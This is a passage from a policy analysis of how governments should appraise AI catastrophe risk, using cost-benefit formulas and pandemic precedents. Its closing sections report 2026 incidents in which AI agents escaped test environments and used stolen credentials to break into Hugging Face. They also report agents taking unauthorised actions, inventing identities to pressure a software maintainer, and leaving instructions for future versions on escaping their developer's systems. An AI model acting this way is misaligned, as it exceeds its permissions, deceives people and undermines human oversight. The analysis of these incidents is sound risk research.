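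An appraiser doesn't have to settle this dispute before comparing measures. Suppose survivable AI accidents cost the United States $50 billion a year, and AI also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. The extinction risk amounts to 34,000 expected American deaths a year, or $340 billion at $10 million each, which is far more than the accident losses. A resilience programme that cut accident losses by a fifth would save $10 billion a year. To match it, a programme against extinction would have to cut the 1-in-10,000 chance by about 3%. An official who thinks extinction is the greater danger could still reasonably fund the resilience programme first if nobody has a credible way to achieve that 3% cut.

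### Undercounting, and some overcounting

Government departments would probably undercount survivable AI losses, much as they did pandemic losses, because each tends to count only the harm within its own responsibilities. If a faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks together, a health department would count the patients and a finance ministry the lost output. Analysts might also assume that other suppliers could step in, as planners did with the just-in-time contracts, but those suppliers may well depend on the same model.

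Appraisals can undervalue or overvalue permanent losses. A standard appraisal would give no value to a loss of control that killed nobody, and with a discount rate of 3% or more it would give little value to later generations. Academic estimates can overvalue permanent losses by extending the value of a statistical life too far or by comparing ten years of benefits with one year of costs. A single total would hide both kinds of error. Appraisers would do better to report survivable losses, the change in risk to people now alive, and any permanent loss beyond that separately. If the first two justify a programme's cost, officials can approve it without agreeing on what they owe to people not yet born.

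## Allowing for a risk that developers create

An AI developer may take more or less care depending on what governments and rival companies do, whereas building a vaccine factory does not make a bat coronavirus more likely to infect people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has an interest in the view that a careful company can keep the risk small. But it is hard to dispute the narrower point that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, so any probability an appraiser uses for an AI catastrophe is partly a prediction about how a few companies will behave.

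### Predicting what developers would do anyway

An appraiser measures a programme's benefit against a baseline, which is a forecast of what will happen without the programme. For AI, the baseline has to include the safety work that developers would do anyway. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that "pragmatic" safeguards would cut the five-year chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe from 21.5% to 12%. If companies would achieve two-thirds of that reduction by themselves, the appraiser can credit a government programme with only about 3 of the 9.5 percentage points.

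An appraiser who assumes no action by developers to reduce the risk will credit the government with work that developers would have done anyway. One who assumes that developers will carry out their published plans will see no benefit in a law that makes those plans compulsory, although the law is meant for companies that would otherwise break their promises. British pandemic planners made both kinds of mistake when they assumed that there would be no countermeasures against influenza and that contact tracing would succeed against a SARS-like disease. Appraisers would do better to use two baselines, one in which developers keep their commitments and one in which competition leads them to drop some.

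Baselines can also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to work such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses earlier in the autumn. Anthropic wanted to use some of the time to protect its model weights better. An appraisal completed in October would probably have credited a security mandate with improvements that Anthropic was about to make voluntarily.

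Developers also hold most of the evidence. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public deception would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward, but neither could check. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Appraisers have their own reason to support this, since they can't estimate a baseline well without knowing what companies already do.

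### Offsetting by developers and their rivals

Public spending can replace private spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year testing whether its models could help people build weapons, and the government opens a testing institute that costs $60 million a year. If the developer cuts its testing budget by $40 million in response, the country gets only $20 million of extra testing. The other $40 million is in effect a gift to the developer, which may spend it on making its models more capable. Public spending is less likely to replace private spending when the government pays for something no company would have bought, such as better defences for hospital computers.

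Rivals can also undo one company's restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the most careful of them stopped for half a year, customers and staff might move to a less careful one, and the risk could rise.

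Amodei thinks a developer can also lead its competitors to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by competing to lead, also encourages others to race towards more powerful systems. Both effects seem plausible, but the evidence for Amodei's is mostly his own account, so an appraiser shouldn't rely on it to offset the risk from racing.

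The basic sum therefore needs two more terms:

annual benefit = ((1 − *o*) × intended reduction in probability × loss) + (remaining probability × reduction in loss) − forgone benefits

Here *o* is the offset, the share of the intended reduction in probability that other people's responses undo. It is negative if rivals copy a safeguard and above one if restraint raises the probability. The remaining probability is what is left after the offset. Forgone benefits are the good that AI would have done without the programme.

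The programme in the opening example cost $200 million a year and was meant to cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1.5% and the harm from $100 billion to $80 billion, a benefit worth $0.8 billion a year. If 40% of the reduction in the chance is offset, the chance falls only to 1.7%. Prevention is then worth $0.3 billion a year and limiting the damage $0.34 billion, for a total of $0.64 billion. If the programme also costs society $0.3 billion a year in forgone benefits, subtracting them from that total leaves $0.34 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio drops from 4 to 1.7. Counting the forgone benefits as a cost instead gives a ratio of about 1.3. The net gain is $140 million a year under either method, so it is the safer figure to report.

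### What six weeks bought

Anthropic's six-week delay is a rare case in which an offset can be estimated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in this model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is this short even if rivals do not respond, because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research.

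Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects that keeping this up while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A two-week rule could therefore gain more time than a six-week delay, because the wait recurs with every new model. But during each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

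These estimates all come from one model with very uncertain inputs, and they measure time, not risk. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment. If it succeeds, its next model will be harder to steal and less likely to misbehave, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. An appraiser would therefore miss most of the intended benefit by counting only the two to three days, but would badly overstate it by assuming that the whole industry had gained six weeks.

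### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI postpones whatever good the technology would do, whereas stockpiling masks has few drawbacks beyond the price of the masks and their storage. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An appraiser should treat that forecast as optimistic because Amodei sells the technology, although the same essay argues for slowing down.

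If a delay postpones a stream of benefits without shrinking it, the loss is roughly:

forgone benefits = *r* × *d* × *V*

where *r* is the discount rate, *d* is the delay in years and *V* is the present value of all the benefits. This is a one-off loss, which an appraiser can spread over the programme's life. At 3%, a true six-week delay costs about 0.35% of *V*, and a delay of two to three days costs about 0.02%. If AI's future benefits were worth $100 trillion today, the shorter delay would cost about $20 billion. Extinction would destroy all of those benefits and much else, so the shorter delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points or even less.

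### How much risk the benefits could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers what chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. This is separate from Jones's later model of safety spending. In the simpler version of the argument, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure Jones admits is made up. People should keep using the AI as long as

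*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI then costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth having. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. They should stop when it reaches 10.

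How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, *v* rises slowly, and people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls to a quarter each time consumption doubles, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. With a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and they should never start.

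Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking to adopt AI at all.

| Value of an extra dollar each time consumption doubles | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to about a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls to an eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

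In the lower two rows, the wellbeing that money can bring has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption adds little, but the benefit of longer lives has no such limit. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people may reasonably accept some risk of early death for that. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI will deliver medical advances, which nobody yet knows. Without them, the 3% chance of extinction that AI specialists gave in the forecasting tournament would be acceptable in the middle row and too high in the bottom one.

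Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because all later generations would live longer too. That result relies on a discount rate so close to zero that the longer-lived future becomes enormously valuable. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, so their acceptable risk would be lower.

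These cutoffs are easy to misuse because they compare adopting AI with never adopting it, while governments mostly have to choose between faster and slower adoption. Jones leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting, but his equations can be applied to the choice of speed too. For the middle row with 10% growth and a 4% risk, adopting AI is better than giving it up for ever, but waiting a year would be better still if it lowered the risk by just over 0.1 percentage points. If AI would halve death rates, waiting would do more harm, so the year would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points.

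### Controls that weaken with time

Restraint may also become less effective over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, observes that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, including some whom the government is trying to keep out, and enforcement takes more work. Export controls and rules on renting computing power raise the cost but mainly stop actors for whom the capability was barely worth the cost already.

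An appraiser should therefore assume that the benefits of such controls shrink each year. If a control is worth $1 billion in its first year and loses a third of its remaining effect each year, it will bring just under $3 billion over a decade. Assuming a constant yearly benefit, as one might for a flood wall, would give $10 billion.

Sytsma recommends using the time a control provides to build safeguards around the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological attack, they might include made-to-order DNA. The value of a control therefore depends partly on whether anyone has funded these safeguards, which an appraiser who assesses the control alone could easily miss.

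### The gain-of-function appraisal

Scientists can create pandemic hazards as well. In gain-of-function research, they give a pathogen new or stronger traits, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some of this work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, according to a draft report by the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon's analysts faced much the same task as someone appraising AI risk, because the same researchers produced the hazard, the benefits and most of the evidence.

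Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes the method for laboratory accidents:

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak

The analysts had the most trouble with the first factor. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, say that human error accounted for most of the risk. In one scenario, a person responding to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was about 30 times more likely to make a mistake than the fan was to fail. Yet the analysts found only one source of human-error data directly from biological laboratories, a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They borrowed error rates for similar tasks from aerospace and nuclear power. Because only the researchers knew how they ran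 their experiments, the analysts interviewed them.

The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the analysts decided their data could support only comparisons, mainly between modified viruses and natural ones. They concluded that an influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people who fell ill would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of altered traits would be less risky than the 1918 influenza strain. Coronaviruses modified to be more transmissible would be riskier than natural ones, but no riskier than the 1918 strain. The analysts also found that security deserved as much attention as safety, because if somebody stole a virus or an infected animal and secretly infected the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents.

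Critics had little time to respond. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained of having less than a month to review a thousand pages, and commented only on the chapter about accidents. The comparison with the 1918 influenza strain is also less reassuring than it sounds, because that strain killed tens of millions of people and, since it no longer circulates, is now mainly a laboratory hazard.

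Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that without absolute numbers, nobody could agree on an acceptable level of risk, and that the dispute distracted from the policy questions. Relative estimates can show which experiment or safeguard is safer, but not whether the research is worth doing. Its benefits are also still disputed. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, found no broad agreement on how far the research has led directly to vaccines.

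Using relative estimates for AI carries a further danger. Gryphon's analysts judged that new influenza studies added little risk of misuse because scientists had already published the dangerous methods. A developer could similarly argue that its next model adds little to what rivals' models can already do. If regulators accept that argument for each release, the total risk can keep rising even though they judge each increase to be small.

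Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and a no-fault national database of accidents and near misses. At $10 million per statistical life, the spending would break even if it prevented one expected death every two years. The advisory board recommended a database, but the White House left it out of its January 2017 guidance. Laboratories were also reluctant to share records that might make them look unsafe. AI companies have the same reason to withhold records, so an appraiser who wants to estimate absolute risks will probably need a law that requires reporting and protects those who report.

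### AI as a cause of pandemics

AI may also make pandemics themselves more likely. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) compares a model to a tutor who stands beside you at the laboratory bench and helps with each problem, which is far more useful than a manual. He cites five cases reported by Anthropic in which researchers used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Some had concealed sensitive parts of their work, but nobody knows whether they meant to build weapons. Five cases are too few to show how far the risk has risen, though it would be surprising if it hadn't risen at all. AI should speed up vaccine research too, but Tabarrok doubts that institutions will get vaccines to people equally fast.

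An appraiser can allow for this by raising the probability in an ordinary pandemic appraisal. If AI increased the yearly chance of a severe pandemic from 2.2% to 3%, a measure that saved $100 billion in each pandemic would be worth an extra $0.8 billion a year. Tabarrok recommends monitoring wastewater, developing libraries of vaccines in advance and planning trials before they are needed. None of these measures slows AI or depends on developers' cooperation, so the offset and the forgone benefits should be close to zero. But the measures would do nothing about an AI system that escaped human control.

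### Making developers bear the risk

Governments can make AI developers pay for harm or get permission before they act, but neither measure works against a natural virus. These measures may cost the government little, but an appraiser still has to count what they cost developers and users.

Liability gives companies a reason to take care. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations, but that liability alone is not enough. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, and after human extinction there would be no courts. Liability therefore works best for accidents that a company could afford to pay for.

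If insurance were mandatory, a developer would pay for the risk through its premiums before any harm occurred, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, although the law limits what they owe. Since insurers cannot easily price an AI catastrophe, the government might have to set the premium and cover losses above some limit.

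Licensing could stop a dangerous model before anyone trains or releases it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but warns that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The 24 American experts in a RAND study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, were more doubtful. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and restrictions on developers the least promising of 11 kinds of measure, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But they gave their answers in early 2025, more than a year before the employees' appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Their ratings also combine how desirable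 a measure is with how likely it is to happen. An appraiser should estimate these separately, because a minister with the power to introduce a measure mainly needs to know how well it would work.

### Planning for impact again

Hallett criticised British planners for neglecting prevention, but they had some excuse, since natural viruses can pass from animals to people in countless places. Governments would have much less excuse for neglecting prevention with AI, because they can direct it at the few companies that build the most advanced systems.

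Governments may well prepare only for the impact of an AI emergency, because the departments that would respond to one have little power over developers. Such preparations would still be valuable for AI-assisted outbreaks and cyber attacks, especially as rival developers can offset preventive measures and controls weaken with time. An appraiser should therefore estimate how developers will respond to a preventive measure before judging it better than preparing for the impact. But preparation alone would give a government almost no protection against a permanent loss of human control.

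## Deciding whether to wait for a warning

A minister shown an uncertain probability and a disputed loss may well ask whether the decision can wait. Officials will know more in a few years, and the Treasury can use the money elsewhere in the meantime. Many people also expect AI to cause a smaller harm first, which would lead governments to take the danger seriously and act. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how many catastrophes would come with a warning and on how governments respond to warnings. Pandemics provide a good deal of evidence on the second point.

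### What waiting can gain

A government that buys protection too early may buy the wrong kind. In 2016, for example, the most impressive AI system played Go, and safety research on game-playing programs might have given little protection against risks from the chatbots that followed.

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 (in billions of dollars, say) over the next ten years, spread evenly, and a programme costing 10 would halve that chance. The programme's expected saving is 10 a year, or 100 in all. If another year of research would raise the reduction from 50% to 60%, a programme that started a year late would save 12 a year for nine years, or 108. Waiting is slightly better than committing to the present version for the whole decade, but a government that could start now and switch cheaply would do better than either.

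Waiting for a warning shot is riskier than waiting a year for better research, because the government leaves the whole risk in place until something goes wrong. This can be tolerable for floods, because people can build a wall after the first flood to protect themselves from the next. But if the first AI catastrophe is unrecoverable, nobody will be able to apply its lessons.

### Working out when waiting wins

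In the example, acting now costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of losing 10,000, so its expected cost is 110. Doing nothing costs 200. Now suppose the government pays for the programme only after a warning, there is a 30% chance that a warning comes, and late action works as well as early action. The expected cost of waiting is:

3 + 200 − 100*w*

Here *w* is the share of catastrophes that would follow a warning. The 3 is the expected cost of a 30% chance of paying 10, and the 100 is what the programme saves if it is always in place in time. If every catastrophe followed a warning, waiting would cost 103, which is 7 less than acting now. If only half did, waiting would cost 153. Waiting costs less than acting now only if at least 93% of catastrophes would follow a warning.

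The threshold is so high because waiting saves very little. It spares the government an average of 7 in programme costs, while each percentage point of catastrophes that arrive unannounced adds 1 to the expected loss. More generally, waiting wins if

*w* > 1 − (1 − *q*) ÷ *b*

where *q* is the chance of a warning and *b* is the benefit-cost ratio of acting now, which is 10 in the example.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of acting now | Share of catastrophes that must give a warning |
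|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 93% |
| Warnings come 5% of the time | 110 | 91% |
| The programme costs three times as much after a warning | 110 | 99% |
| The programme works 80% as well after a warning | 110 | Waiting never wins |
| The risk is 0.4% instead of 2% | 30 | 65% |
| The programme costs 50 instead of 10 | 150 | 65% |

Waiting therefore makes most sense for programmes that are barely worth their cost. Assuming that late action works as well as early action is generous to waiting, because a government that learns of poor security only when a model is stolen can't get the model back. Even if a warning came before every catastrophe, late action would have to be at least 93% as effective as early action for waiting to be the better choice.

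### Which step is irreversible

Economists have a formal version of the argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying a step that can't be undone. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming. If the owner waits, the forest may turn out to be worth 320 or only 60, with even odds, and in the second case the owner can still clear it and end up with 140. Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for a promise to preserve the forest forever.

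In the example, the irreversible step is clearing the forest, so waiting means leaving it alone. For AI, the step most like clearing the forest is building or adopting a system that people may be unable to withdraw. A safety programme is closer to leaving the trees standing, since a government can cancel it if the danger turns out to be small. But the government can't recover the money it has already spent, so an appraisal has two irreversible losses to compare, as the OECD points out for climate change. In the worked example, one loss is 10 and the other is 10,000.

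*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the adoption of AI. In its model, AI raises growth but may also lead to a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, people start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster lower that belief only to about 8%. If a disaster happens, half the industries that have adopted AI cannot stop using it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

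In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with AI's capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with a long future of high growth. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits the result to cases where the damages are large.

The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however much AI they use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms may appear only through use, and that it can then be best to adopt AI faster in order to find them. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and might also do damage of 4. If nobody can learn anything, it is worth adopting when the chance of damage is below 25%. If full use reveals the damage and people can then stop, it is worth trying at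 anything up to 40%. If they can't stop, they should adopt it fully at the start only when the chance is below 14%. (These figures ignore discounting, and the 40% corrects a sign error in the draft's formula.)

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, and the argument is persuasive for those harms. It does not justify running an experiment that might end in extinction, because nobody would be left to use the result.

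### What earlier outbreaks changed

The worked example also assumes that a government acts whenever it gets a warning. Governments had four major warnings before COVID-19: SARS in 2003, the influenza pandemic of 2009, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, and MERS, which caused a serious outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

| Place | Main warning | What changed | By early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
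| Taiwan | SARS | Central command centre, stocks of protective equipment | Checked passengers from Wuhan from 31 December 2019 |
| South Korea | MERS | Legal powers to trace contacts, fast approval of tests | Approved a test about two weeks after its first case |
| Singapore | SARS | Alert system, specialist hospital | Traced early cases well, but later had large outbreaks in migrant workers' dormitories |
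| Canada | SARS | National public health agency | Had thrown away about 2 million expired masks in 2019 |
| France | 2009 influenza | Cut back after complaints of overspending | Surgical masks down from about 1 billion to 117 million |
| United States | 2009 influenza, Ebola | White House pandemic unit, set up in 2016 | Unit merged into another in 2018; masks used in 2009 mostly not replaced |
| Britain | 2009 influenza, MERS | New influenza strategy; a MERS exercise in 2016 | No plan for large-scale contact tracing |

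A bad outbreak seems to help a country handle the next one, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore all had deaths at home from an earlier coronavirus, then changed their plans and kept the changes. Because the earlier disease was also a coronavirus, their preparations suited COVID-19 unusually well. Canada had 44 deaths from SARS but still let much of its preparation lapse. SARS barely affected New Zealand, which did very well in 2020 by closing its border and abandoning its influenza plan.

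Britain had a good opportunity to learn from South Korea's MERS outbreak. Alice, a British MERS exercise, asked officials to study South Korea's response and compare quarantine with self-isolation, but it had led to few changes by the time COVID-19 arrived. Scientists made better use of such warnings than most ministries did. Research on the MERS virus had already shown how to stabilise the protein that several COVID-19 vaccines use.

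Three out of seven is not a proper estimate, because these are just well-known cases. But if governments acted on 40% of warnings, the expected cost of waiting in the worked example would be 161, even if a warning came before every catastrophe. Waiting would be the better choice only if governments acted on at least 93% of warnings.

### Paying for false alarms

Ministers have some reason to hesitate. In February 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of 1918. President Ford obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated that autumn. No pandemic came, but the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one recipient in 100,000. About 30 people died, and officials stopped the programme in December.

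An appraiser should judge the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme by what officials knew in March of that year, even though people remember it as a fiasco. Its total cost, including the deaths and illness attributed to the vaccine, can be put at $1.5 billion in today's money. If a pandemic would have killed 200,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them, the benefit would have been $1 trillion at $10 million per life. The programme would have broken even at a 0.15% chance of a pandemic, and few experts at the time would have put the chance that low. This calculation leaves out the loss of trust in later vaccination campaigns, which nobody has measured well.

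Officials also made the avoidable mistake of treating making the vaccine and injecting it as one step, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised in their study of the episode for the government. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread beyond the base. They would still have paid much of the cost, but the vaccine would have harmed nobody.

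A government that waits for warnings will get false alarms. In the worked example, warnings come 30% of the time and catastrophes 2%, so at least 28 of every 30 warnings would not be followed by a catastrophe. A government that acts on them properly will look foolish most of the time. In 2009 France bought 94 million doses of vaccine for a mild pandemic and used them on about 6 million people, and the criticism that followed helps explain why the stock of masks shrank.

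### COVID-19 as a test of slow takeoff

People who study AI risk distinguish a fast takeoff, in which advanced AI arrives suddenly, from a slow one, in which the economy speeds up over several years first. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) argues that a slow takeoff is less reassuring than many people think. It would give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. COVID-19 offered the same opportunities, and most institutions wasted them. They had not adapted the lessons of SARS to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China and mostly failed to buy equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

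The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus, but that a slow AI takeoff would give them years. He also argued that developers can fix the causes of dangerous behaviour before they release a system, whereas health officials could only limit the damage from a virus that already existed. Shah first added that the pandemic had brought many new problems, then conceded that governments had also failed at familiar ones. Another commenter, Wei Dai, was more pessimistic than Krakovna and expected AI risk to become a partisan issue.

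Shah's point about prevention is good, but it depends on developers and governments taking the early failures seriously. Krakovna later returned to the post with mixed evidence. Britain had delayed its lockdown for the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, although they knew that early lockdowns worked better. But most governments had reacted faster to Omicron. Krakovna took some hope from this, at least for warnings similar to those that institutions had met before. Governments might learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but a system that hid its intentions would be a new kind of problem.

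### The incidents of 2026

There were a series of possible warnings about AI in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a supposedly "highly isolated" test environment had reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models appear to have chosen the target themselves, to get information they needed for their task.

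Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different kind of failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

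AISI disputes news reports that called this another escape, because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents broke the rules in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not be sure whether the agent thought it was in a test. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model behaved this way.

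In August, further disclosures showed that two more OpenAI models had escaped their tests and that one had broken into a real website, as Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that by late September OpenAI had twice paused the training of its strongest models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were each investigating a backlog of unexpected behaviour, tens of thousands of episodes in all. The second pause ended on 1 October.

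OpenAI too may have had a warning before the July break-in. A group of state attorneys general wrote to the company on 3 August, citing reports of earlier internal "red flags". *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the incidents, says that one of these was an agent that had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to get out of OpenAI's systems.

Governments responded differently to the break-in. President Trump had signed an order on vetting powerful models in June, before it happened, so that order wasn't a response. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the position in late September. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called testing "clearly insufficient" and hoped to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree international principles, though he doubted that the risks were existential. Trump called talk of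 AI risk a hoax and worried about losing the lead to China. The White House had reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, while members of both American parties were asking for legislation. AISI restricted internet access in its tests and added monitoring that can block an agent while it is running.

### Warning shots, or too mild to matter

Nate Soares, who has long argued for halting the development of smarter AI, told the reporters on the July story that people should take the break-in as a warning shot. *Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, also argues that such incidents can be enough. It says that most people aren't indifferent to AI risk but haven't been paying attention, and that events like the one at Hugging Face make them notice. It rejects the comparison with disasters such as Chernobyl because politicians could safely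 wait for those, while an AI catastrophe might kill them too. It adds that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. A commenter disagreed, arguing that most people's beliefs change only when something affects them emotionally, although a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is much less hopeful. It lists conditions a warning would have to meet to produce effective action. Among other things, the warning would have to come in time, be sudden, surprising and vivid, clearly involve AI, and turn people against further AI development. A policy would also have to be ready to adopt. The July break-in clearly involved AI, since OpenAI itself blamed its models, but it was not very vivid, since most people noticed no harm. Turning people against further AI development may be the hardest condition to meet, because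 companies will want AI to defend themselves after an AI-assisted cyber attack and to find a vaccine after an AI-designed outbreak.

People can also disagree about whether a warning has happened at all. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, the writer Gwern commented that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). In AISI's incident, for example, one reader sees a model that deceives strangers to finish a task, and another sees a badly configured test.

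Even a warning that everybody accepts may not slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a disaster harms the leader as much as the follower, so learning that the disaster would be worse doesn't make being first any less attractive. The warning can even speed companies up if each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the model, only a change in what companies stand to gain or lose, such as liability for harm, slows the race. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, which is an extreme description of the AI industry. OpenAI did pause after its incidents, so companies respond at least a little.

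The nuclear record suggests that prior preparation matters a great deal. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments had agreed two binding treaties, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them. But the treaties only covered notifying neighbours and sending help after an accident, not making reactors safer.

### When an appraiser should accept waiting

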